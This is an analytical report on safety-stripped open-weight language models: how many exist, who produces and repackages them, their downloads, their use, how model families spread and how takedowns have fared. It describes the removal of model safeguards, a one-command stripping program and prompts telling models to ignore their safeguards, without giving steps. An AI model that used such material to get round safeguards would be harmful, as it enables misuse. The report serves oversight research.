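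Newer evidence on how long computers stay online comes from the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), another network in which users' computers store and exchange files. In *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022), 87.6% of 467,134 online sessions lasted under 8 hours and 2.5% lasted more than a day. *Peer2PIR* (2024) cites measurements in which computers advertised fewer than half of the content blocks for two days or more, and a small share for much longer.

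IPFS programs also delete content that is no longer in use, unless the computer's owner marks it to be kept ("pins" it). *Efficient Data Management for IPFS dApps* (2024) explains that the network does not replace lost copies by itself. A file therefore still depends on somebody choosing to keep it online.

Short stays are therefore still common in a newer network, although a session on IPFS is not quite the same as time spent seeding one file. The other figures from Kaune and colleagues describe public BitTorrent in 2008 and 2009. The general pattern may well still hold, but nobody seems to have checked whether outages still last two days or whether seeds still return in 64% of cases.

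### Findings that may carry over to AI models

Demand for a new file is concentrated in its first days. Guo and colleagues found this in the records of one tracker, and Kaune and colleagues confirmed it on a much larger public site. Their fitted exponential curve had an average error of 4.8% on a logarithmic scale and fitted popular torrents best. Open models also seem to attract most attention soon after release, so demand for them may follow a similar curve, even if over a different time scale.

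Popular files tend to outlive obscure ones, but early popularity is a weak guide to how long a particular file will last. Pouwelse and colleagues compared the lifetimes of over 14,000 large files with their number of seeds ten days after release and found that the seed count did not accurately predict lifetime. Some files with a single seed lasted a long time. In the 2009 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 82% of active torrents had ten users or fewer. An obscure file can survive if one person is determined to keep it online, and it is hard to identify such a person from download figures.

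A file that seems to have disappeared can come back from private copies, and so could a deleted AI model. But BitTorrent programs put old files back online automatically, while someone has to decide to upload a model again, so the 64% is not an estimate of how many deleted models will return.

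## Counts of safety-stripped models and their downloads

Four counts of safety-stripped variants on Hugging Face appeared between August 2025 and September 2026. Their totals range from about 6,000 to more than 12,000 repositories, and two sets of download figures differ by a factor of four. Much of the disagreement comes from repackaged copies and from models that were never trained to refuse.

### How each count was made

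Sokhansanj found the 8,608 repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* by searching for 18 terms that people commonly use to advertise missing safeguards. The search ran until 9 September 2025 and covered only models that generate text. A keyword search misses variants whose makers do not advertise the missing safeguards, and it picks up some models that do not belong in the count. One term, "role-play", describes a use and is weak evidence of whether a model refuses requests.

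Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, also tried to find uncensored models that were not advertised as such. They collected 17,104 text models, mostly by searching for similar terms, and linked them in a graph to their parent models and training datasets. They then labelled 2,436 models and 171 datasets as censored or uncensored and trained a neural network to predict the labels of the rest. For example, the network can use a model's link to a dataset known to contain harmful material to predict that the model probably complies with harmful requests, even if its description is uninformative.

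The network correctly classified 98.9% of the labelled models held back from training, compared with 74% for keyword matching. But the test labels came largely from uploaders' descriptions of their models, so the 98.9% mostly measures agreement with those descriptions. The network flagged 11,598 models as of 1 July 2025. Lin and colleagues also used a wider definition than Sokhansanj, counting any model without proper safeguards, including models that had never had any.

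The most recent count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers repositories published from January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs used 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and listed everything 15 prolific accounts published. It then used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 excluded 30% of them and divided the rest into 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. Nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

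The fourth figure comes from an NPR news story, WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models stripped by one method, compared with about 600 in 2024. The figure leaves out models stripped by other methods and presumably includes repackaged copies.

### The totals without repackaged copies

Three of the counts give enough detail to subtract the copies, and the results are much closer together than the totals:

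| Count | Data up to | All models | Repackaged copies | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | 8,647 | 2,951 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | at least 4,609 | at most 3,999 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | 8,164 | 4,018 |

The subtraction is rough. In Sokhansanj's count, the copies are repositories that contain GGUF files, but some producers publish such files themselves and some repackagers use other formats. The remainder from Lin and colleagues' count includes models that never had safeguards, and 10a Labs left out everything published before 2024. Still, an estimate of 3,000 to 4,000 distinct stripped models by early 2026 fits all three counts better than any of the totals does.

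Compressed copies of models comply with harmful requests almost as often as the originals. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful prompts to a sample of models and found that compressed copies answered 68% of them without refusing, compared with 72% for the originals. The 84 models in the sample that counted as uncensored answered 69%, and the 22 censored ones answered 23%.

These results are reasonably close to the 80.0% and 19.2% that Sokhansanj measured, given how different the tests were. Lin and colleagues searched the answers for 227 stock refusal phrases. Sokhansanj used 50 other prompts and had GPT-5 judge the answers, after checking its verdicts on 300 of them against manual ones. Model size made no consistent difference, and some stripped models with 14 billion weights complied as often as models several times larger. In both tests, the stripped models failed to comply with a fifth to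 a third of the prompts. Many of the repositories in these counts therefore contain models that sometimes refuse.

### Why one download total is four times the other

The repositories in Sokhansanj's dataset had 43.1 million downloads, excluding 837 repositories with no available figure. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million for all 11,598 models. Growth over time cannot explain their higher total, because Lin and colleagues collected their data two months before Sokhansanj did.

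Their list of the most downloaded models provides a better explanation. The top ten had about 85 million downloads, nearly half of the implied total. Seven of the ten are unmodified releases: three versions of Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral AI, and four older models from the research group EleutherAI. These models may well answer harmful requests, but nobody removed any safeguards from them. The three Mistral models alone had 42.5 million downloads, almost as many as Sokhansanj's entire collection.

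Without the top ten, about 94 million downloads remain. Another 15 models had more than a million downloads each, and between 15 and 38 million together. If these are mostly developers' own releases too, they can also be excluded, which leaves between 56 and 79 million downloads for the other 11,573 models. Sokhansanj's repositories averaged about 5,500 downloads where a figure was available, and at that average 11,573 models would have had 64 million. The two sources are therefore compatible once the most popular models are excluded, provided the assumption about those 15 is right.

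For stripped variants in the narrow sense, 43 million downloads is the better starting point. That figure is probably somewhat low, since it omits unlabelled variants and repositories without a download figure. It also counts requests to a server, not people. The averages are a poor guide to a typical variant, because 92% of the models Lin and colleagues studied had at most 10,000 downloads.

Sokhansanj's figures for compressed models are harder to trust. They put compressed models at 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, or about 4.3 million. Yet the largest repackaging account, which mainly publishes compressed models, had over 9.2 million downloads on its own. Sokhansanj inferred compression from names and tags and treated repositories without a clear label as uncompressed, so many compressed models were probably counted as uncompressed. The low download share is therefore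 weak evidence that most people prefer the full-sized versions.

### Stripped variants as a share of the hub

Three weeks after Sokhansanj's search ended, *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* reported a raw total of 45.4 billion downloads for the whole hub. The stripped variants Sokhansanj found therefore accounted for just under 0.1% of downloads. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from Alibaba, had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all those variants combined.

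This comparison makes stripped variants look rarer than they are among chatbots, because most downloads from the hub are of small models for tasks such as sorting text or recognising images. Decoders, the type of model behind chatbots, accounted for about 3.5 billion downloads, only 9.5% of the total for the 50 most downloaded publishers. Downloads of stripped variants are equal to about 1.2% of that decoder figure. The true share could be lower, because smaller publishers also release decoders, or higher, because the keyword search missed some variants. Longpre and colleagues' total of 2.2 billion downloads is not a suitable denominator, because it excludes same-day repeats, which Sokhansanj's figures include.

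Safety-stripped variants made up about 0.4% of the hub's repositories in autumn 2025, by Sokhansanj's count, and just under 0.5% in early 2026, by 10a Labs' count. The methods differ too much to show a trend, but neither figure is evidence that stripped variants are taking over the hub.

Most repositories of any kind get few downloads. According to theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, the hub grew from 2.43 million models in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August. About 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Thousands of new stripped variants could therefore appear with little change in the number of people using such models.

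### Many producers and few repackagers

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that produce stripped models and 1,011 that repackage them. Only 24% of the producers also repackage models. Most producers (61%) have published a single model, but 22 accounts made 31% of the originals.

Repackaging is far more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 copies, and the largest alone made 36%. The largest account takes public requests, has around 3,000 discussions on its request page, and uses automation to help convert models. 10a Labs saw no sign that repackagers coordinate with producers. Repackagers take whatever is public, and some work through user requests. Only 6% of the more than 26,000 models from one of the three accounts are stripped, so it seems to convert stripped models along with everything else.

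Downloads are also concentrated among a few accounts. In Sokhansanj's data, the top five accounts had 60.6% of the downloads, the top ten had 76.8% and the top 20 had 85.8%. The abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, and 10a Labs repeats this, but it must be a mistake, because 5% of the 1,303 accounts would be 65 accounts, which could not have a smaller share than the top 20.

There are on average 2.4 repackaged copies per original, but the number varies widely. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine each. Without that producer, the average is about 1.9. At the upper end, repackagers published 73 copies of a stripped model that a company selling access to AI models had commissioned from a well-known producer. Because the copies are so unevenly distributed, many originals may have none.

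The copies are the closest thing on a hub to extra seeds in a BitTorrent swarm, but a BitTorrent user becomes a seed automatically after downloading, whereas almost nobody who downloads a stripped model republishes it. Even if a different person had published each of the 8,164 copies, that would be very few people compared with tens of millions of downloads. The number of public copies depends much more on a few busy accounts than on the size of the audience. 10a Labs argues that the copies make models hard to remove, but evidence on takedowns is needed to establish whether they outlast a deletion.

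### Automation and the supply of new variants

Lin and colleagues found that the number of new models in their set, including repackaged copies, rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. They date the first 36 models to 2 March 2022, but Hugging Face shows that date for all models created before then.

Sokhansanj saw growth slow in mid-2025 and linked this to a shortage of notable new base models. The slowdown did not last. In November 2025, producers began to use a new program that strips a model with a single command. According to 10a Labs, they published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before that and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after, so roughly 44% of all the originals in the count date from the later period.

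The timing makes it fairly clear that the program caused much of the increase. It produced none of the originals published in October but 132 of those published in November, or 55.5% of that month's total. The remaining originals, about 106, slightly exceeded the earlier monthly average, so the program seems to have added to the supply without replacing other methods.

In the first quarter of 2026, the program accounted for 54% of new originals, or about 183 of 338 a month. That would explain roughly three-quarters of the increase. The program's true share may be larger, because 38% of all originals have no label identifying the tool. Part of the increase may also come from earlier growth that the 22-month average does not show.

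Automation brought in new people and made them more productive. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. People who used the program made an average of 4.6 models each, and 48.7% of them stopped after one, compared with between 69% and 75% of people who used fine-tuning methods.

Repackagers may not have kept pace with the growth in originals. Total uploads peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026. If about 338 of these were originals, there were at most 1.6 to 2.2 copies of each, below the overall average of 2.4. This calculation is crude, and some of the newest models may not have had time to attract copies, but it suggests that copies will not necessarily quadruple when originals do.

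Producers choose base models that are popular and available. About half of Sokhansanj's repositories were based on Meta's Llama models. Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 16.6% of the repositories created before March 2025 and 32.1% of those created afterwards. 10a Labs found that models of Chinese origin rose from 1% of new repositories in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, before settling at around half. It attributes the rise to the wide availability of Qwen, since producers do not seem to have turned to Chinese models in general. The most prolific producer of Chinese-based variants uses Chinese models for 61% of its bases, but other leading producers still work mainly with Western ones. Producers also favour models that run on ordinary hardware, and 41% of all the repositories contain models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

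### Applications that use stripped models

Someone who downloads a stripped model may never do anything harmful with it, and some people have legitimate reasons to use one, such as security research. Because the models run on people's own computers, nobody can monitor requests as a chatbot company can, and WYSU describes the evidence on use as anecdotal. The examples include X users who said they had made pornography with such models, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI.

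Public software provides more systematic evidence, but only about what people build and share. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to a stripped model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing tools another 16%. An AI classifier judged 25% of the applications explicitly malicious, 75% ambiguous and none harmless, but again nobody checked the results by hand.

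Human reviewers found a much lower rate of malicious use. Two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues spent seven days reviewing 1,045 GitHub repositories and found 229 applications using models from the study's uncensored set. They judged 14 of these, or 6%, to be malicious. Eleven were for "not safe for work" role-play and three for storytelling of the same kind. Such material is often erotic, but one of the 14 imitates Hitler. Most of the other 215 appeared to have benign purposes. The rates could differ because 10a Labs searched later and more broadly, because of how it defined malicious use, or because its classifier made errors. The 25% figure is weak evidence until someone reviews a sample of the 1,643.

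Most of these applications probably have few users. GitHub users can give a repository a star to show approval, and the 1,643 repositories have about 11,600 stars, an average of seven each.

The number of new applications grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before automation increased the supply of stripped models. 10a Labs links the growth to ease of installation rather than to supply. By then, a popular program for running models locally had a mature library from which users could install a model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention that program, while those for 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models, available in the library by default, powers 30% of the applications.

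This explanation is plausible, and the surge in supply came too late to be the original cause. But a general increase in AI projects on GitHub would produce much the same curve. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing these applications with similar ones built on unaltered models.

Lin and colleagues also identified the underlying models for 65 commercial websites that advertised uncensored services, and 52 of these offered at least one model from the study's uncensored set. "Not safe for work" role-play was the most common service, on 37 sites, while 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had over 14,000 active users. On three underground forums, the researchers found only 32 listings that mentioned models from the set, and 20 of those promoted applications.

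Large commercial platforms offered very few stripped models. Sokhansanj found one among the 529 models available through OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many companies. People who want a stripped model therefore have to run it themselves or use a specialised service.

### What people run on exposed servers

A few researchers have observed self-hosted models in use by scanning the internet for computers that their owners left publicly accessible. Many of these computers run Ollama, a program for using models on one's own machine, and anyone who connects to it can see which models are installed.

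SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, covered 175,108 such computers in 130 countries over 293 days. The most common models came from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. At least 201 computers, or about one in 870, had a standard prompt telling the model to ignore its safeguards; the scan captured only some of the prompts. Such prompts leave the weights unchanged, so the count does not show how many computers had a stripped variant.

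Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet every day for a year from February 2025 and found 152,137 addresses and 26,087 different model names. The ten most common names all belonged to mainstream models but accounted for only 34% of the observations, so the rest could include many safety-stripped variants. The number of different names visible on a single day rose from 1,797 to 5,643 over the year.

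Nobody seems to have published a count of the model names that indicate a stripped variant. Such a count would measure installed models, which download figures cannot, and show how long people keep them. Across all models, half of the names that Xu and colleagues recorded were visible on 18 days or fewer, while a few popular ones were visible almost every day.

Even then, the sample would be unusual, because more than half of the addresses whose type the researchers could identify belonged to cloud and hosting companies. Both scans would normally miss someone who runs a stripped model on a laptop at home.

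### How soon the first variant appears

None of the four counts gives the delay between a base model's release and its first stripped variant, and no other published study seems to give it for the major releases of 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence is Sokhansanj's chart, which shows monthly additions jumping after the releases of Llama 2 in July 2023 and Mistral's models that autumn. Monthly figures are too coarse to distinguish a delay of an hour from one of three weeks.

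NPR reports that the automated program can strip a model's safeguards in as little as a few minutes. One producer used it on models from 72 base families in 79 days, or almost one new family a day. Many of those base models may have been out for months, so this rate measures one person's output, not how fast people react to a release. A popular new model of moderate size will probably have a stripped version within a few days of release, but that is an inference from these figures.

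Hugging Face's creation dates would let a researcher measure the time between a developer's announcement of a model and the creation of the earliest stripped variant descended from it. The announcement is a better starting point than the creation of the developer's own repository, which may have existed privately before the launch. Some early variants will have disappeared or will lack a parent tag, so the measured delay would be an upper bound. The same dates would also show how long repackagers take to copy a new variant, which matters if the original is soon deleted.

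## What family trees of models show about how derivatives spread

People can alter either the developer's release of an open model or a version someone else has already altered. If most start from the release, the number of derivatives depends mainly on interest in it. If most build on each other's versions, every derivative can lead to more, and the process could continue without the original. Family trees of the models on Hugging Face give some idea of which is more common.

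### Rebuilding a family tree

Laufer and colleagues collected the parent tags of the 1.86 million models in their dataset through the hub's public interface, which returns at most 1,000 models at a time. Each tag links a child model to its parent, and joining the links that share a model produces a tree with the base model at its root.

One brand can include several trees. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion weights, for example, have separate trees because each is a base model. Merged models have several parents, so they can connect separate trees. They are still much rarer than other derivatives, but Laufer and colleagues suggest that if they become popular, nearly all models could form a single connected network.

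One example is the family tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. The tree has five generations, made up of IBM's model and 146 derivatives. IBM's model has 18 direct children, five fine-tunes and 13 compressed copies. Only two of the fine-tunes and none of the compressed copies have children of their own, and one of those two fine-tunes has far more descendants than the other.

The remaining 128 derivatives must all descend from those two fine-tunes, so almost nine in ten derivatives of Granite 3.1 came through someone's altered version. None of the compressed copies had derivatives of their own, which is typical. Laufer and colleagues found that compressed models and adapters are far less likely than fine-tunes to have offspring. A safety-stripped variant could therefore start a new branch, but its repackaged copies will usually produce no further derivatives.

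### One source or a chain of copies

Structural virality is a measure of whether a tree grew mostly from one source or through long chains of copying. Goel and colleagues developed it to study how content spreads online. It is the average number of steps between two members of the tree, taken over all pairs. For a tree of n models, where d(i, j) is the number of parent–child links on the path between models i and j, the formula is:

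ν = Σ d(i, j) / (n(n − 1)), summed over all i ≠ j

If all 146 derivatives of Granite 3.1 had come directly from IBM's model, any two of them would be two steps apart, and the tree's structural virality would be 2(n − 1)/n, or 1.99, where n is 147 because it includes IBM's model. If each model had instead come from the one before it in a single line, the structural virality would be (n + 1)/3, or 49.3. Real trees fall between these extremes.

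Laufer and colleagues found that structural virality was "quite low" in many trees, meaning that most of the copying in those trees was from a single source. Yet some models were nearly 40 generations from the root. Such long chains may involve fewer than 40 people, since one person could retrain and upload the same model repeatedly.

Their counts of fine-tunes make it possible to estimate the size of each generation, though they do not do this themselves. They found 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tune, 40,922 chains of three models and 10,965 chains of four. Each fine-tune has one parent in this part of the data, so every chain of three ends in a different model with a grandparent, and every chain of four in a different model with a great-grandparent. Subtracting one count from the next gives:

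| Generation | Fine-tunes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 150,150 | 79% |
| Second | 29,957 | 16% |
| Third or later | 10,965 | 6% |

On average, five first-generation fine-tunes have led to one in the second generation. At that rate, a family would soon stop growing if people no longer worked from the original. The data also contain about 119.8 million pairs of siblings, so the average fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings. A few very large families account for most of these pairs.

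This estimate leaves out adapters, merges and compressed copies, and the newest fine-tunes had little time to be built on. Even so, the pattern clearly differs from BitTorrent, because most people work from the original model, which the hub keeps available. Most derivatives therefore do not depend on the survival of any other derivative, although a single fine-tune can sometimes matter a great deal, as with Granite 3.1.

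### How families grow

Laufer and colleagues used creation dates to plot the growth of the ten largest trees. The number of models followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelling off. A torrent whose arrivals decline exponentially has no slow early phase, because it gains the most downloaders on its first day.

The slow start may reflect the time it takes to train a model and adapt software to a new release. A count made in the first few days could greatly understate how large a family will become. But the ten largest trees are an unusual sample, and most families may never reach a period of rapid growth.

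Attention seems to come sooner than derivatives. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), the model received over 13,000 likes in its first month and almost 19,000 in just under three months, so about two-thirds came in the first month.

A brand's number of derivatives can keep growing after its older trees have levelled off, because the developer keeps releasing new base models. According to Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, the Qwen family gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of the year, or roughly 40,000 in all. The family had 151,448 derivatives by the time of that report, and 凤凰网 reports over 170,000 at the end of November.

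### Licences as a brake on spread

Many developers use a licence to restrict what people may do with a model and its derivatives. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parent–child pairs and found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 15% of them.

Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the data, and 84% of these changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. The licences for Google's Gemma and several of Meta's Llama models came near the beginning. Permissive licences, which allow almost any use, and copyleft licences, which require derivatives to stay under the same terms, came near the end.

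Gemma's licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of it, and prohibits certain uses, such as sexual chatbots. When a derivative of Gemma had a new licence, that licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which prohibits such uses.

Giving a model a new licence label does not cancel the original terms, and some uploaders may have broken those terms without realising. About 30% of derivatives have model cards that include automatically generated text, so many people evidently put little work into the description. Whether or not the change was deliberate, someone who finds a model labelled Apache 2.0 may never learn that the original came with restrictions.

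Laufer and colleagues interpret the drift as a sign that the pressure to be open outweighs the fear of legal action. This is plausible, but they measured which licences were listed for the models, not whether developers followed them. The 85% of children that kept their parent's licence may include models that violate it, and a safety-stripped variant can easily be one of them.

A restrictive licence does not seem to deter people from altering a model. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, observed that FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, an image model from Black Forest Labs, had the most fine-tunes and adapters on the hub "despite its non-commercial license". Laufer and colleagues rank a closely related model, FLUX.1-dev, first. However, hobbyists can make adapters for their own use without breaking a non-commercial licence, so this popularity is not evidence of violations.

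Licences may have more influence on which model people choose to start from. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, Hugging Face attributes Qwen's lead partly to its Apache 2.0 licence, along with its frequent releases and wide range of sizes. But a licence is unlikely to deter someone who has already decided to remove a model's safeguards.

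### How unevenly people download models

A large family tree can consist mostly of models that hardly anyone uses, because a tiny share of the hub's repositories gets nearly all the downloads.

Downloads are a little less concentrated among the very top models than Hugging Face has suggested. Its March 2026 report attributes 49.6% of downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. The figure appears to come from Longpre and colleagues, who took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Because the list changed from week to week, their sample contained 2,875 different models, which together had 49.6% of downloads.

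Old, small models dominate download totals. According to The AI Wire, none of the 25 most downloaded models dates from 2026, while 13 date from 2022. Only one of the 25 is also among the 25 most liked. Where the size is known, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.

Longpre and colleagues also used trained annotators to record how each of the 2,875 models was made. Fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, models trained further on general data for 16%, and compressed models for 4%. So derivatives accounted for at least 41% of downloads in this sample.

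The share of downloads that go to models two or more steps from a base is less clear. Longpre and colleagues put it at 7%, but the shares they list for the second step alone add up to 16% (7%, 5% and 4%). The 7% may refer to something narrower, or one of the numbers may be wrong. Even at 16%, most downloads would be of base models and their direct derivatives.

These figures also don't measure how much outsiders contribute. Developers often train a chat model from their own base model, and this counts as a derivative under the annotators' instructions. A popular chat model made this way would count towards the 7% even if nobody else had modified it.

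### Which families attract derivatives

The most popular base for new derivatives has changed about once a year. Lambert and Brand track around 1,500 leading language models and count the fine-tunes and adapters that people make from them each month. Mistral's share of new derivatives peaked at 57% in December 2023, and the share of Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when Meta's was down to 11%.

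Total counts change more slowly because they include everything made in earlier years. *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated dataset on the hub, breaks them down by type. *hf derivatives monthly* puts these four developers at the top:

| Developer | Derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 134,553 | 70% | 21% | 7% |
| Google | 74,703 | 52% | 43% | 4% |
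| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 97% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Meta | 38,818 | 34% | 54% | 9% |

Meta's figure leaves out 14,116 derivatives of models from its older Facebook account. Google's figure covers 350 base models, so it includes much more than Gemma.

The dataset probably misses many compressed copies. It lists 9,564 for Qwen models, whereas The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions alone. Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of those conversions.

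Alibaba told reporters in August that Qwen had over 300,000 derivatives, about twice the 151,448 that Hugging Face had just counted, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Some of the difference may come from models on other sites or from models that mention Qwen without naming it as their parent.

Qwen's lead over Meta is larger in downloads than in derivatives. Hugging Face counted 2,045 million Qwen downloads in 2026 up to August, and Fortune (2026) reports 227 million for Meta, a ratio of nine to one. Qwen had only 2.6 times as many derivatives, presumably because many derivatives of Meta's models were made when Llama was the most popular base.

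### Stripped variants and the popularity of their base

If makers of stripped variants simply use whatever model is popular, each base should have about the same share of stripped variants as of all derivatives. No published study seems to have tested this directly. A rough comparison is possible by setting the figures from Lambert and Brand beside those that Sokhansanj and 10a Labs give for stripped models:

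| Base | Share of all new derivatives | Share of stripped variants |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44% in August 2024, 11% in February 2026 | About half of all those found by September 2025 |
| Qwen | At least 40% from May 2025, 69% in February 2026 | 16.6% before March 2025, 32.1% from then to September |
| Gemma | About 10% from May 2025 | No comparable figure |
| All Chinese models | 70% in February 2026 | 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then around half |

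Stripped variants have shifted from Llama towards Qwen, as other derivatives have, but not as far. Llama's share of about half covers all the years since 2023, including those when Llama led everywhere, which helps explain why it is so high. The 2025 figures for Qwen are easier to compare, and its share was lower among stripped variants than among derivatives in general. The same was true of Chinese models as a group in early 2026.

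Differences in method could explain part of this. The counts of stripped variants include repackaged copies, which Lambert and Brand leave out. If repackagers preferred Llama, they would raise its share of stripped repositories even if producers had moved to Qwen. Many Qwen derivatives may also be adapters for narrow tasks, which nobody would need to strip. A base's popularity is therefore a reasonable guide to whether it will have stripped variants, but a poor guide to how many.

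The concentration that 10a Labs found at 3 to 8 billion weights does not seem to be peculiar to stripped variants, because models of about this size are popular for all purposes. Among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, those with 7 to 9 billion weights account for 33.8% of downloads, and those under 10 billion for about 75%. The comparison is inexact because the two sources use different size ranges and 10a Labs counts repositories rather than downloads.

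### Missing and false parent tags

Missing parent tags split a tree into separate families, and false ones can put a model in the wrong place. For example, if someone compresses a fine-tune but names the original base as its parent, the tree shows the compressed model as a child of the base instead of a grandchild. Both errors make trees look shallower than they are, so they may explain part of the low structural virality that Laufer and colleagues found.

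Repackaged copies can have the opposite effect. Unsloth, which republishes models in formats ready for fine-tuning, is now the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, according to the August report. A model trained from Unsloth's copy of Qwen is one generation further from Alibaba's release than a model trained from the original, although the copy didn't change the model's behaviour. The derivative may also count towards Unsloth's total instead of Qwen's.

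Some uploads are spam. Lambert and Brand attribute an outlier in the June 2024 figures mostly to spam that got through their filter.

### Recovering lineage from the weights

A model's weights contain evidence of its origin that does not depend on what the uploader says. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little, so the weights of a parent and child are normally much more alike than those of two models trained separately. But similarity alone doesn't show which model came first, and a person can disguise it by deleting some weights or training the model further.

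Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, developed a test that is meant to be harder to fool. It requires the weights of the suspected parent (θ_P) and child (θ_C), as well as those the parent had before its own training began (θ_0). The first step is to construct a third model that represents what fine-tuning changed:

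θ_Δ = θ_0 + θ_P − θ_C

If a certain weight started at 0.10, was 0.50 in the parent and is 0.47 in the child, its value in the third model is 0.13, which is the starting value plus the 0.03 difference between parent and child. The test then runs all three models on the same inputs and converts their responses into lists of numbers. For a true parent and child, the parent's numbers should roughly equal the sum of the other two models' numbers, because the parent's knowledge should match the knowledge retained in the child plus the knowledge that was lost or altered. The test accepts the relationship if the match is above a chosen threshold.

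A true parent and child must meet this condition, but meeting it does not strictly prove that two models are related. Shang and colleagues report that the test worked reliably for classifiers, image generators and language models, even when someone had tried to disguise a model's origin. They also designed it to reject false claims, such as presenting a model's grandparent as its parent.

The test is meant for ownership disputes, in which the parent model's developer hands over the starting weights and test inputs. Outside researchers who want to map a hub usually have neither. Scale is another obstacle, since 1.86 million models form about 1.7 trillion pairs. Comparing only models with the same design and size would greatly reduce that number.

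Checking stripped variants would be more manageable because most of them probably come from a few dozen popular bases, but the test would still have to be very accurate. If it wrongly matched unrelated pairs 1% of the time and its errors were independent, comparing one variant with 50 unrelated bases would produce at least one false match about 39% of the time. A researcher could reduce this problem by accepting only the closest match, which would usually identify the base model but not every step between it and the variant.

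## What happened when models were taken down

When a repository disappears from a model hub, its page and public download count usually disappear too. Few researchers have listed the same repositories at two different times, so most evidence on durability comes from a handful of removals that attracted attention when they happened. These removals are natural experiments, because someone deleted a group of models for reasons unrelated to any study and other people could then look for copies.

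The models in these cases include a leaked base model and tens of thousands of adapters for making images of real people. Most were not safety-stripped variants, but the comparison is still useful because in each case a company wanted the models gone and some users wanted to keep them.

### How often ordinary repositories disappear

Some repositories disappear without a takedown because their owners delete or rename them. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) used a list of 52,227 language models from a snapshot of the hub on 17 March 2024. After finding that three models they wanted to inspect were gone, they checked the whole list and could no longer open 95 of the repositories, or 0.2%.

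Ajibode and colleagues say only that this happened between the start and end of their study. The yearly rate would be about 0.4% if the study lasted six months, or about 2% if it lasted one month. Both are tiny compared with BitTorrent, where 38% of new torrents in 2008 lost all their seeds within a month.

The rate for new uploads is probably higher. The list included only models that were still on the hub on the day of the snapshot, so it would miss most of those deleted within a few days of being uploaded. It also left out nearly three-quarters of the language models on the hub because they had no identifiable base model. Many of these may have been experiments, which owners are more likely to delete.

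### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the complete files on 4chan, an anonymous forum. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, users promptly put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests.

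By then the requests could achieve little. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the model was already available through several torrents. People could still get the files from one another even if the hubs deleted every page. Meta told CyberScoop that it still considered its release strategy a good balance between responsibility and openness.

The LLaMA leak is good evidence that a takedown can come too late to contain a popular model. It doesn't show how much Meta's takedown requests slowed the spread, because nobody seems to have counted the copies in circulation or recorded how many Meta got taken down.

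Meta's terms restrained some developers. A Stanford University team made Alpaca, a derivative that follows instructions better than Meta's original model, but withheld its weights while discussing their release with Meta. Unlike an anonymous uploader, a university is easy to sue and has a reputation to protect. Legal pressure may therefore reduce the number of derivatives from established developers without affecting the people most likely to remove a model's safeguards.

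The leak is also weak evidence about long-term survival. Meta released Llama 2 openly in July 2023, and after that most people had no reason to look for a leaked copy of the older model.

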